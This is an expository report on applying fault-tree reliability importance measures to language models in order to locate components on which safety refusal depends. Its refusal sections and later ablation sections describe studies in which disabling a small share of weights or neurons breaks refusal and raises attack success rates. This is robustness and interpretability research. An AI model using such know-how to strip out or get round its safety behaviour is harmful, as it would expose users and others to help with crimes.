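# Finding single points of failure inside AI models with reliability importance measures

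## Fault trees, and the parts of a language model

Reliability importance measures are numbers that rank the parts of a system by how much the risk of failure depends on each. Engineers compute them for nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft, usually from a fault tree, which is a diagram of how failures of single parts combine into a failure of the whole. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also have parts, and even a small model has tens of thousands. Developers train these models to behave safely, for instance to refuse requests for help with a crime. If that refusal depended on one part, engineers would call the part a single point of failure. It is an open question whether importance measures can find such parts inside a model, and stating it precisely requires some terms from both fields.

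### A small fault tree

*An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* (Andrews and Lunt) traces the method to Watson, an engineer at Bell Telephone Labs who worked on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s. NASA was slower to commit to it. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), the agency calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the moon and returning them safely early in the Apollo programme, found it unacceptably low, and gave up most quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

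The analyst starts from the failure to be explained, called the top event, and works backwards in small steps, identifying only the immediate causes at each step. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are a blocked tap or a lack of water reaching it. A fault at the water company would appear further down the tree, if at all. The branches end in basic events, usually failures of individual parts that the analyst has decided not to break down further. Gates join the events. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, that of an AND gate only if all of them do, and that of a voting gate if at least a set number do, such as two out of three. Every event either happens or does not, so the analyst must record a pump running at half speed as either working or failed.

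Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a system with two pumps side by side and one valve in line with both, which together supply water to a set of nozzles. The top event $T$ is that no water reaches the nozzles. Write $A$ for "pump 1 fails to run", $B$ for "pump 2 fails to run" and $C$ for "the valve fails closed". With $+$ for OR and $\cdot$ for AND, the tree comes down to

$$T = C + A \cdot B.$$

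A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. All three failures together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, since the valve failure alone is enough. This system has exactly two minimal cut sets, $\{C\}$ and $\{A, B\}$. The valve is a single point of failure because $\{C\}$ has only one member. The second pump protects only against the loss of the first.

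The same equation, negated, gives the ways to stay safe. With a prime for "does not occur",

$$T' = C' \cdot (A' + B') = C' \cdot A' + C' \cdot B'.$$

The minimal path sets are the smallest sets of parts whose working is enough to prevent the top event. Here they are the valve with pump 1 and the valve with pump 2. Every minimal cut set shares at least one member with every minimal path set, because otherwise the whole cut set could fail and leave a path set working. The valve is a minimal cut set by itself, so it must be in both path sets.

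A single point of failure can be hard to spot, as in the example computer that Ruijters and Stoelinga describe in *Fault Tree Analysis*. The computer has two processors, of which it needs only one, three memory units, of which it needs two, one bus (the shared wiring that carries data) and one power supply. The bus is clearly a single point of failure while the machine is in use. The power supply is one too, because both processors draw on it and its failure satisfies both inputs of the AND gate that joins them. This is easy to miss because the supply sits below that gate, where redundancy seems to cover it.

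Cut sets show which combinations of failures are enough to make the system fail, but not how likely those combinations are. Suppose the valve sticks once in 10,000 demands and each pump fails, independently, once in 20. Both pumps then fail together once in 400 demands, 25 times as often as the valve sticks, so the valve is the smaller risk even though it is a single point of failure. Importance measures use such probabilities to compare parts. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual ones: Birnbaum importance, Fussell-Vesely importance (roughly, the share of the risk that involves a given part failing), risk achievement worth (how many times larger the risk is if the part has certainly failed) and risk reduction worth.

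A fault tree built only from AND, OR and voting gates is coherent, meaning that if some set of failures brings the system down, adding another failure never brings it back up. Trees with a NOT gate can break this rule, and Ruijters and Stoelinga remark that this often indicates a modelling mistake. Coherence matters later in this report, since nobody designed language models to have it.

### What is inside a transformer

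Before drawing a fault tree, the analyst must decide how small to make the parts. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook*, call this the limit of resolution. Their example is a desk telephone, which can be treated as a single instrument, as a collection of screws and transmitters, or as molecules. When the aim is to calculate a failure probability, they advise stopping at parts for which failure data exist. A language model can also be divided at several levels, but these overlap in ways that screws and transmitters do not.

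Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It turns every token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test animal, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. A layer does not replace it. The layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream $x$ after layer $\ell$ is

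$$x_{\ell} = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} a_h + \sum_{i} n_i\, w_i .$$

The terms $a_h$ come from the layer's attention heads. Each head copies information from other token positions to the current one, which is how information about a name can reach a later pronoun that refers to it. The terms $n_i w_i$ come from the neurons in the layer's second half, the feed-forward block (MLP). Each neuron computes one number, its activation $n_i$, and adds $n_i$ times a fixed vector $w_i$ to the stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into scores for the next token.

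Every head and every neuron adds a separate term to that sum, which makes a language model look similar to a pumping system. Researchers can remove one term and observe the effect, an operation called ablation. But later layers take the altered stream as input, so their terms change too, whereas stopping one pump does not change the design of another.

The heads and neurons that the architecture supplies need not be the parts that matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls individual neurons "poor units of interpretation", because one neuron is often active for several unrelated things and one concept often involves many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, traces this idea to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts distributed over many units, which predates transformers.

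This is why researchers study directions. Each state $x$ of GPT-2 small's residual stream is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space can be described by a unit vector $r$, and the dot product $x \cdot r$ measures how far the state lies along it. A direction might represent "this text is French" or "this request is harmful" even when no single neuron does. At most 768 directions in this space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the widely held hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, though this causes some interference between the concepts.

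Nobody hands the researcher a list of these directions. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. As *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) puts it, in effect, the autoencoder maps activations to a representation with more dimensions, most of them zero at any moment. In a common version,

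$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{j} f_j\, d_j ,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training pushes $\hat{x}$ to match $x$ while a penalty keeps most of the $f_j$ at zero. Each $f_j$ is a feature and $d_j$ is its direction. With luck, a feature responds to something that a person can recognise, such as legal language or a request for medical advice. By mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters, according to Barez and colleagues.

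Features have drawbacks as basic events for a fault tree. The problems listed in the survey include features that are never active, duplicates, features that split into several, and features that differ when the autoencoder is trained from a different random seed. Unlike an inventory of pumps, a list of features can therefore change from one training run to the next. Features, neurons and heads also describe the same activity in different terms, so a tree that listed a feature and the neurons behind it as independent parts would count the same failure twice.

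### Refusal, and how researchers score its loss

Safety-relevant behaviour includes honesty and acting the same way whether or not anyone seems to be watching. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, groups toxicity, hallucination and failed refusal together as faults that researchers have linked to fairly localised components. It also reports that many safety behaviours correspond to roughly linear directions in the residual stream. Refusal is the most studied, largely because it is easy to elicit and count. Researchers can send the model a harmful request and see whether it declines.

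The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) measure this rate in a common way. They give 100 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with seven billion weights, and count a response as a success for the attacker if it lacks certain key refusal phrases. After they disabled 0.19% of the model's weights, chosen for their importance to safety, the rate was 53%. With 100 requests, the standard error of that rate is about five percentage points.

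Counting missing phrases takes little compute, but a model so damaged that it produces gibberish also produces no refusals. Karamat and Chamon therefore report accuracy on a general test alongside the rate, and it barely moved, from 52.2% to 51.6%. This rules out wholesale collapse but does not establish that the 53 answers contained anything harmful. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that ablating the 50 top-ranked "safety neurons" of Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model, changed the template of its responses without producing harmful content. A scorer that depends on stock phrases could mistake such a rewording for a lost refusal. On requests about suicide, the same ablation made the refusal firmer, from "am unable to" to "cannot", which is a small change but in a direction that is impossible in a coherent system. Some researchers have a second model judge whether each response is harmful,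 which takes more compute and introduces the judge's own errors.

Choosing a score means choosing a top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts define the top event wrongly "a surprising number of times", and that everything below it is then wrong too. "The response lacks a refusal phrase" and "the response gives usable help with a crime" are different top events, and they may well have different cut sets. The limit of resolution matters just as much. The 0.19% in Karamat and Chamon's experiment is about 13 million weights. An analyst who treats them as one component has found a single point of failure, or something near it, but if each weight counts as a component, the analyst has found a very large cut set and doesn't yet know whether it is minimal.

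### The question, and how far anyone has got with it

A fault tree for a language model could have loss of refusal as its top event and heads, neurons, directions or features as its parts. No published study appears to have tested whether Fussell-Vesely importance, risk achievement worth and related measures would then give a useful ranking of what refusal depends on. Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found none that computes either of the first two measures on the features of a language model, though they could have missed a paper in an engineering journal.

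*A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) is the closest match by name, but it applies AI to ordinary fault trees. It trains a neural network to estimate the Fussell-Vesely importance of their events, and also prompts a chatbot to calculate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) is closer in approach and comes from a field where these measures are routine. It switches off individual neurons in a model adapted to reactor safety. With one neuron off, an answer about Swedish guidelines for severe accidents used a generic phrase instead of naming specific institutions. The paper assigns roles to neurons based on a qualitative reading of such answers.

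Several papers use parts of this method under other names. For networks with binary weights and activations, *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (2021) defines a neuron's importance as the relative loss of accuracy when its output flips, $(A - A^{*})/A$, so a fall from 90% to 81% scores 0.1. It also conjectures that redundant networks have a low variance of these scores across neurons, which is close to saying that all neurons are about equally important in a network without single points of failure.

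*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a cut set without using the term. Masking four particular neurons together raised a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by up to five or six orders of magnitude, while masking any one, two or three of them did only mild damage. The four neurons are therefore a minimal cut set for the top event "loss of language ability", and a ranking based on testing neurons one at a time would have missed all of them.

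*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searches 14 candidate heads of GPT-2 small for the smallest path set, meaning the smallest set of heads that is enough to carry the information a task depends on. In a much smaller network, trained to tell odd counts from even ones, the smallest such set shrank from four units to three between two points in training. The network was perfectly accurate at both points, so two models that behave identically can evidently have different path sets.

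The closest formal work is *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). It studies circuits, subnetworks that reproduce a behaviour faithfully without the rest of the model, and "blocking-sets", sets of components whose disturbance breaks every circuit that leaves them out. The paper proves that the smallest blocking-set is the smallest set that shares a member with every circuit, and that the smallest circuit is the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking-set. Cut sets and path sets are related in the same way. In the pumping system, the valve by itself is a cut set because it lies on both paths. The paper's proof assumes monotonicity, which plays the same role as coherence in a fault tree. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses design and reports a training method that makes the neurons behind safety behaviour more redundant.

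Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth also require a probability that each part fails. Engineers take it from the service records of pumps and valves. A neuron does not wear out, so it is not obvious what its failure rate would refer to, except in the case Karamat and Chamon have in mind, where memory is corrupted on a phone or similar device.

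## What each importance measure computes

Suppose for now that engineers know the failure probability of every basic event. A system of three parts is then enough to show how the measures work and where they disagree. Its top event occurs if part A fails, or if parts B and C both fail, so $T = A + B \cdot C$. This is the pumping system again, with A as the valve. A fails once in 1,000 demands, B and C each fail once in 10, and the failures are independent. The risk $R$, meaning the probability of the top event, is

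$$R = 1 - (1 - 0.001)(1 - 0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.01099.$$

A is a single point of failure, but because it is the most reliable part by a factor of 100, three of the five common measures do not rank it first.

### A straight line for each component

Pick one component, write $X$ for its failure probability, and hold all the other probabilities fixed. The component has either failed or not, so

$$R = X R_1 + (1 - X) R_0 ,$$

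where $R_1$ is the probability of the top event if the component has failed and $R_0$ the probability if it works. Because failures are independent, the state of this component carries no information about the others, and neither $R_1$ nor $R_0$ depends on $X$. Collecting terms gives a straight line,

$$R = aX + b, \qquad a = R_1 - R_0, \qquad b = R_0 .$$

In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä derive the same line from the list of minimal cut sets. The term $aX$ comes from the cut sets that contain the component, and $b$ comes from the rest.

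If A works, the top event requires both B and C to fail, so $b = 0.01$ for A. If A has failed, the top event is certain, so $a + b = 1$ and $a = 0.99$. If B works, only A's failure can cause the top event, so $b = 0.001$ for B. If B has failed, the failure of either A or C causes the top event, so $a + b = 0.1009$ and $a = 0.0999$. Both lines pass through the present risk of 0.01099, since $0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01$ and $0.0999 \times 0.1 + 0.001$ both equal that value.

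Four of the five measures compare points on this line: the risk with the component working ($b$), the risk with it failed ($a + b$), and the present risk $R$ between them. The fifth, Fussell-Vesely importance, is very nearly such a comparison. According to Borgonovo (2022), in *Reliability Importance Measures*, the failure probability is still linear in each component when the system is not coherent, but the slope can be negative.

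### The effect of losing a component

The slope $a$ is the component's Birnbaum importance, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Rausand's *Component Importance* gives three equivalent ways to calculate it. The first is the derivative of $R$ with respect to $X$. The second is the difference $R_1 - R_0$, which most fault tree programs use. The third, for coherent systems, is the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system fails if this one fails and works if this one works. A is critical unless B and C have both failed, so its importance is 0.99. B is critical only when C has failed and A works, so its importance is $0.1 \times 0.999 = 0.0999$.

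Rausand recommends using Birnbaum importance to decide where to look for better data. Finding good failure probabilities is one of the slowest parts of a reliability study, so analysts can start with rough guesses, compute the importance scores, and then spend most of their time on the components with high scores.

The component's own failure probability does not appear in $a$. Haugen and Rausand note in *Importance of Basic Events* that this may be seen as a weakness, and it has an odd consequence for backups. If B is replaced with a better part that fails once in 100 demands, B's Birnbaum importance stays at 0.0999 while C's falls to 0.00999, so the more reliable part is now ten times as important. This makes sense if importance is understood as the effect of losing a part, because losing B leaves the system relying on the less reliable C.

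Structural importance is a version of the measure that needs no probabilities. Karanta, in *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, describes it as the proportion of the other components' possible states in which the component is critical. For each part in the example, the other two can be in four combined states. A is critical in three of them and B in one, so their structural importances are 0.75 and 0.25. Game theorists call the same quantity the Banzhaf value. Its drawback is that it treats a state in which half the plant has failed and one in which everything works as equally likely. Karanta considers measures that assume equal failure probabilities uninformative for practical decisions.

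Risk achievement worth (RAW) uses the same end of the line, but as a ratio:

$$\mathrm{RAW} = \frac{R_1}{R} = \frac{a + b}{aX + b} .$$

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk achievement worth (RAW) for the US nuclear regulator in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. They recommended it for choosing which features of a plant most need reliability assurance and maintenance, since it shows how much the risk would increase if a feature stopped working. The RAW is $1/0.01099 = 91$ for A and $0.1009/0.01099 = 9.2$ for B. Some publications subtract 1, which would make these 90 and 8.2.

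Because $R_1$ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so RAW cannot exceed $1/R$, which is 91 in the example. A reaches this maximum, as does any single point of failure, because its failure makes the top event certain. Birnbaum importance, however, can rank another component above a single point of failure. If B failed in half of all demands and C in nine out of ten, B's Birnbaum importance would be 0.90 and A's only 0.55, because C would rarely be working when B failed.

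Although RAW can identify single points of failure, its ceiling also prevents it from showing which ones deserve the most concern. Laitonen and Niemelä, who work for Finland's nuclear regulator, consider a pipe, a valve and a pump in a row, where the failure of any one stops the flow. The pump fails 1,000 times as often as the pipe, but all three have a RAW of 98.9.

RAW has a low maximum in a system that often fails anyway. Suppose $R$ is the share of harmful requests that a language model answers with every component intact. If $R$ is 0.5, no component can have a RAW above $1/R = 2$, even if removing it makes the model answer every harmful request. A small RAW is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with $1/R$.

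### A component's share of the present risk

The remaining three measures concern the risk that the system already carries. They are easiest to follow as counts. In 100,000 demands on the example system, the top event occurs 1,099 times on average:

- in 99 cases A has failed, but B and C have not both failed;
- in 999 cases B and C have failed and A works;
- in 1 case all three have failed.

Criticality importance is the share of top events in which the component has failed and is critical, so that repairing it alone would get the system working again. The formula is

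$$\frac{aX}{R} = \frac{aX}{aX + b} .$$

This is 99 out of 1,099, or 0.090, for A and 999 out of 1,099, or 0.909, for B. Borgonovo credits the measure to a 1998 paper by Cheok, Parry and Sherry. Rausand suggests using it to set maintenance priorities, because when the system is down, repairing the component with the highest score is most likely to bring it back.

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) bears the names of J. B. Fussell, who published it in 1975, and W. E. Vesely, a co-author of both of the fault tree handbooks from the nuclear regulator and NASA. It is the share of top events in which at least one minimal cut set containing the component has occurred:

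$$\mathrm{FV} = \frac{P(\text{a minimal cut set containing the component occurs})}{R} .$$

The single case in which everything has failed now counts for all three parts. A's share is therefore 100 out of 1,099, or 0.091, and B and C each have a share of 1,000 out of 1,099, or 0.91. The shares add up to 1.91 rather than 1 because B and C are in the same cut set, which counts in full for each of them.

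Risk reduction worth (RRW) is the factor by which risk falls if the component can never fail:

$$\mathrm{RRW} = \frac{R}{R_0} = \frac{aX + b}{b} .$$

Making A perfect would reduce the risk from 0.01099 to 0.01, an RRW of 1.10. Making B perfect would reduce it to 0.001, an RRW of 10.99. Vesely, Davis and their colleagues defined RRW alongside RAW, but intended it for deciding where to spend money on improvements. RRW always ranks components in the same order as criticality importance, because it equals $1/(1 - aX/R)$.

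The RRW formula divides by zero when one perfect component would remove all the risk. Rausand points out that this happens in a system of only two parallel components. The difference $R - R_0 = aX$, which Rausand calls the improvement potential, avoids the problem. It is 0.00099 for A and 0.00999 for B. Because no real pump is perfect, Rausand also gives a "credible" version, which compares the present component with the best one available.

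### Two definitions of Fussell-Vesely importance

Criticality importance and FV differ by one case in 1,099 in the example, and many engineers use the names interchangeably. Laitonen and Niemelä define FV as $aX/(aX + b)$, which is the formula for criticality importance. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) distinguish the two in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* and call criticality importance "fractional contribution". They show that the two are equal under the rare-event approximation, which adds up the probabilities of the cut sets and ignores the chance that two occur at once. In the example, this approximation gives a risk of 0.011 and an FV for A of 0.0909 by either definition.

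The approximation is good when failures are rare, as they are at a nuclear plant. Bäckström and colleagues show what happens when failures are common, using a system that fails if any two of its three parts fail. If each part fails half the time, the cut-set definition gives every part an importance of 0.75, while fractional contribution gives 0.5. The two differ because sometimes all three parts have failed. Each part then belongs to a cut set that has occurred, but repairing that part alone would not fix the system. Bäckström and colleagues, who work for a company that makes risk analysis software, recommend fractional contribution for setting priorities because it equals the fraction of risk that making a component perfect would remove.

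That seems right for language models too, where the relevant probabilities may be far from small. Anyone who reports FV or one of the other ratios for a model component should say which formula they used. For example, Bäckström and colleagues use a "risk decrease factor" that is the inverse of RRW, so B's score would be 0.091 instead of 10.99, and a low value would mean an important component.

Laitonen and Niemelä warn that some programs miscalculate RAW because they set $X$ to 1 in the list of cut sets without simplifying the list afterwards. In the example, the risk when A has failed would then be $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$, which is impossible for a probability, and RAW would be 91.8, slightly above the ceiling.

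### Which component comes first

| Measure | Formula | A | B and C (each) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | $a$ | 0.99 | 0.0999 | A |
| RAW | $(a+b)/R$ | 91 | 9.2 | A |
| Criticality importance | $aX/R$ | 0.090 | 0.909 | B and C |
| FV | cut sets containing the component, as a share of $R$ | 0.091 | 0.91 | B and C |
| RRW | $R/b$ | 1.10 | 10.99 | B and C |

Both orders are correct. An engineer with the budget to improve one part should choose B or C, since a better A could remove at most 9% of the risk, but should choose A when deciding which part must never go out of service. A search for single points of failure is meant to find parts like A, and ranking these three parts by FV alone would put A last even though it is the only single point of failure.

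The disagreement comes entirely from the failure probabilities. If all three parts failed once in 10 demands, A would rank first on every measure, with an FV of 0.92 against 0.09 for B and C. More generally, if every component has the same $X$, only $a$ varies between them, since $R$ is the same for all. RAW equals $1 + a(1 - X)/R$, so it rises with $a$, as do criticality importance and RRW. All of these measures then rank the components in the same order as Birnbaum importance. No component can score higher than a single point of failure on RAW, so none can score higher on the other measures either.

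Neurons in a language model have no service records from which to estimate failure probabilities. If an analyst therefore assigns every neuron the same probability, several importance measures may agree on the ranking, but this agreement follows from the assumption and is not evidence that the ranking is right.

### Comparing a system before and after a change

RAW, RRW, criticality importance and FV all depend on both the component and the risk from the rest of the system. Dividing by $R$ does not change a ranking within one system, because $R$ is the same for every component, but it does affect comparisons between two versions of a system, as Laitonen and Niemelä show by improving their pipe, valve and pump.

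The first change adds a second pump and valve alongside the originals, which reduces the risk from about 0.0101 to 0.0000211. The pipe fails as rarely as before, and its failure still stops the flow. But its RAW rises from 99 to 47,400 and its FV from less than 0.001 to 0.47 because the other risks have shrunk, while its Birnbaum importance stays at 1.00.

Next they make the pipe ten times as reliable, then do the same for the second pump. The last change reduces that pump's FV from about 0.83 to 0.33 but raises its RAW from about 830 to 3,300. Under a rule that classes a component as high-risk if its FV exceeds 0.1 and its RAW exceeds 1,000, the pump would become high-risk because it had become more reliable.

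Laitonen and Niemelä trace this to a formula that links the two measures:

$$\mathrm{RAW} = 1 + \mathrm{FV}\left(\frac{1}{X} - 1\right),$$

where FV stands for $aX/R$. Once $X$ is known, either measure determines the other, so plotting both adds little. They propose plotting Birnbaum importance against failure probability instead. A component then moves sideways if it becomes more reliable, and up or down if its backups change. The product of the two coordinates, $aX$, is the amount of risk that a perfect component would remove.

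Karanta notes, however, that relative measures usually give rankings that are less sensitive to input uncertainty than absolute measures do. The pipe example is still a serious warning for anyone who retrains a model and then checks whether its safety behaviour has become less concentrated. If retraining reduced the overall risk, the RAW of an unchanged component would go up, and a reader could easily mistake that for growing dependence on the component.

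### Thresholds at nuclear plants

Importance measures have affected decisions most directly in nuclear power. In 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that lets plant operators sort equipment by safety significance and drop some special requirements, such as certain tests and quality checks, for equipment of low significance. The current text, in the eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, contains no numerical thresholds for importance measures. It requires operators to use a risk model of their own plant, assess entire systems rather than selected components, preserve defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) and have a panel of experts do the sorting.

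The thresholds are in an industry guideline from 2005 by the Nuclear Energy Institute. NEI treats a component as a candidate for the safety-significant category if any one of three conditions holds:

- its FV, summed over all the ways it can fail, exceeds 0.005;
- the largest RAW among its individual failures exceeds 2;
- the largest RAW among the common-cause failures it takes part in, where several components fail for one shared reason, exceeds 20.

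Under the guideline, analysts can also use RRW in place of FV, since each can be calculated from the other. An FV of 0.005 corresponds to an RRW of about 1.005.

The guideline's example is a motor-operated valve with six failure events, including failing to open and being closed for maintenance. Their FVs add up to 0.0108, which is over the limit, although none is over it individually. The valve's largest individual RAW is 1.7, which is under the limit. The RAW for a common-cause failure of this valve and two others is 54, which is well over, so the valve qualifies on two of the three conditions.

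The NRC accepted this method, with some clarifications, in a 2006 guide. That version is still the latest in the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* list of guides, although a review in June 2025 identified issues for future consideration. The NRC is now overhauling its licensing rules, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) notes that new draft guidance on alternative safety criteria still relies on the expert panel process in the 2006 guide.

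The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the regulator, doubted thresholds from early on. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the committee's letter to the regulator's chairman, describes one rule then in use, under which a component counted as highly significant if its FV exceeded 0.005 and its RAW exceeded 2, or if its FV exceeded 0.1, or if its RAW exceeded 100. The committee pointed out that other plants used other numbers, and that nobody knew how such choices related to the risk of core damage.

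The choice can change whether the valve qualifies. Leaving common-cause failures aside, the valve has an FV of 0.0108 and a RAW of 1.7. It qualifies under the 2005 guideline but not under the rule quoted in the letter, which applies the lower FV limit only when RAW is also above 2. In the three-part example, the letter's rule puts every part in the high category. A qualifies only through the combined condition, because the ceiling of 91 keeps its RAW below 100 even though its failure always causes the top event.

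The committee found that some operators had stopped using importance measures. These operators instead used success paths, which correspond to path sets, to choose what to protect. The committee agreed that this approach may have advantages for defence in depth.

Its second warning was that importance measures depend on the quality of the risk model behind them, and will be distorted if the model covers fires, shutdown periods or human error incompletely. Suppose the analyst of the three-part system has overlooked a power supply that B and C share, which fails five times in 1,000 demands. The supply is a single point of failure and a more likely cause of the top event than A, but it is missing from the ranking. The true risk is 0.0159 rather than 0.01099, and A's true RAW is 63 rather than 91. According to the NRC's 2006 guide, plant risk models typically have a gap of this kind, because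 they leave out common-cause failures that cross from one system to another.

An exaggerated risk can also distort the results. If a model overstates the danger from flooding, for example, $R$ is too large, and components that have nothing to do with floods look less important than they are. Under NEI's guideline, analysts in such a case compute the measures twice, with and without the flood risk, and a component qualifies if it passes either time.

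The committee also warned that a group of components can be significant even when none of its members is. Analysts usually compute the measures one component at a time, but a decision, such as relaxing the tests on all valves of one type, may affect many components at once. In the three-part system, B alone has a RAW of 9.2, but B and C together have a RAW of 91, the same as A. The guideline's valve has a RAW of 1.7 by itself and 54 when it fails with two others. The four neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* are an extreme case because they matter only when masked together.

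## What counts as a component, a failure and a probability in a model

Engineers who analyse a plant start with a parts list, a record of how each part breaks and an estimate of how often, but nobody has these for a language model. Before computing an importance measure, the analyst has to choose the components, define failure for each component and for the model as a whole, and assign each component a probability of failure. Each of these choices can change the ranking of components, and it is unclear whether there are correct probabilities to assign.

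### Components

Researchers can ablate almost any piece of a transformer, from a single neuron to the whole residual stream at a given layer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with large pieces and then moving to smaller ones.

A head computes a new output at every token, so the analyst must also decide whether a failed head is off for one token or for the whole response. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) shows that duration matters by flipping single bits in models of roughly four to nine billion parameters. A flipped bit in an activation affects one pass through the model, while one in a stored weight also affects every later pass. Flips made while the models were reading the prompt lowered their average score on a programming test from 42.4% to 40.2% for activations and to 38.2% for weights.

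Connections between components can also fail, even when the components themselves work. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested a published circuit in GPT-2 small by ablating everything outside it. The circuit's score changed when the ablation removed connections instead of whole components.

A score for a large component may not measure the effect of losing that component. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023), a method for finding the parts of a network most vulnerable to hardware faults, scores bits, neurons and layers. A layer's score is the average of its neurons' scores, so it estimates the effect of a fault in one random neuron of the layer, not the effect of losing the whole layer. Because of the averaging, a layer with one very fragile neuron can score the same as a layer whose neurons are all slightly fragile.

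### Failed states

A valve can stick open or stick closed, and engineers enter these in a fault tree as separate basic events. A component of a model can also fail in several ways, depending on what replaces its normal output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main replacements:

- zero ablation sets the output to zero;
- mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts;
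- resample ablation uses the output from another prompt, chosen at random;
- counterfactual ablation uses the output from a matched prompt that lacks the information of interest;
- optimal ablation, their own proposal, uses whichever constant does the least damage.

Any replacement deletes information about the prompt, and an importance measure should capture the damage from this deletion. But a replacement can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

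Their argument for optimal ablation is short. Let $M(X)$ be the model's normal prediction on a random prompt $X$, and $M(X; a)$ its prediction when the component's output is fixed at $a$. With a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that measures how far apart two predictions are, the expected damage is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Zero ablation gives $g(0)$, mean ablation gives $g$ at the mean, and resample ablation gives an average of $g$ over many values. Optimal ablation searches for the minimum of $g$, so none of the other three can give a lower value. Since all four methods delete the same information, any damage above the minimum must come from spoofing. This argument doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the prompt and may carry some information about it.

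Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2 small by having it predict the next word of a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, so the next word should be "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. With those three methods, most of a typical component's apparent importance was therefore due to the value that replaced its output.

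The choice also affected how the components ranked. The ranking from counterfactual ablation, which many researchers prefer when matched prompts exist, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 with that from zero ablation. Zero has no special meaning in most of a transformer, so an output of zero may be an unusual signal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining good performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

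*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions often push a network into states outside its natural distribution. An ablation might therefore break refusal through a mechanism that never operates in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested its methods for detecting such misleading interventions by adding pathways to a pretrained model. These pathways had no effect on the test prompts, so the methods could be scored against a known answer.

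*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, includes a simple check. It records a component's normal activations, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures how far a replacement $a$ lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)} .$$

By default, it flags any value with $D > 2$. This suits a single neuron but is too low for a component with many dimensions, because the average of $D^2$ over normal activations equals the number of dimensions. With 64 dimensions, normal activations typically have a $D$ of about 8, so the default would flag nearly all of them.

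Optimal ablation seems the best way to measure how much a model relies on the information in a component. It is poorly suited to simulating an attack, because it finds the replacement that does the least damage, while an attacker would look for the one that does the most.

### The top event

The analyst also has to say when a model has failed. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines the violation rate of a property as the share of a stated set of inputs on which the network violates it, and counts the network as defective if the rate reaches a chosen limit. When the property is refusal, the violation rate is the attack success rate.

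This allows two top events. If the top event is "the attack success rate exceeds 10%", then a component whose loss raises the rate from 2% to 9% scores zero, while one whose loss raises it to 11% is a single point of failure. If the top event is "the model answers a harmful request drawn at random from this set", its probability is the attack success rate, and each component's score reflects how much its loss raises that rate. The rest of this section uses the per-request version because it loses less information.

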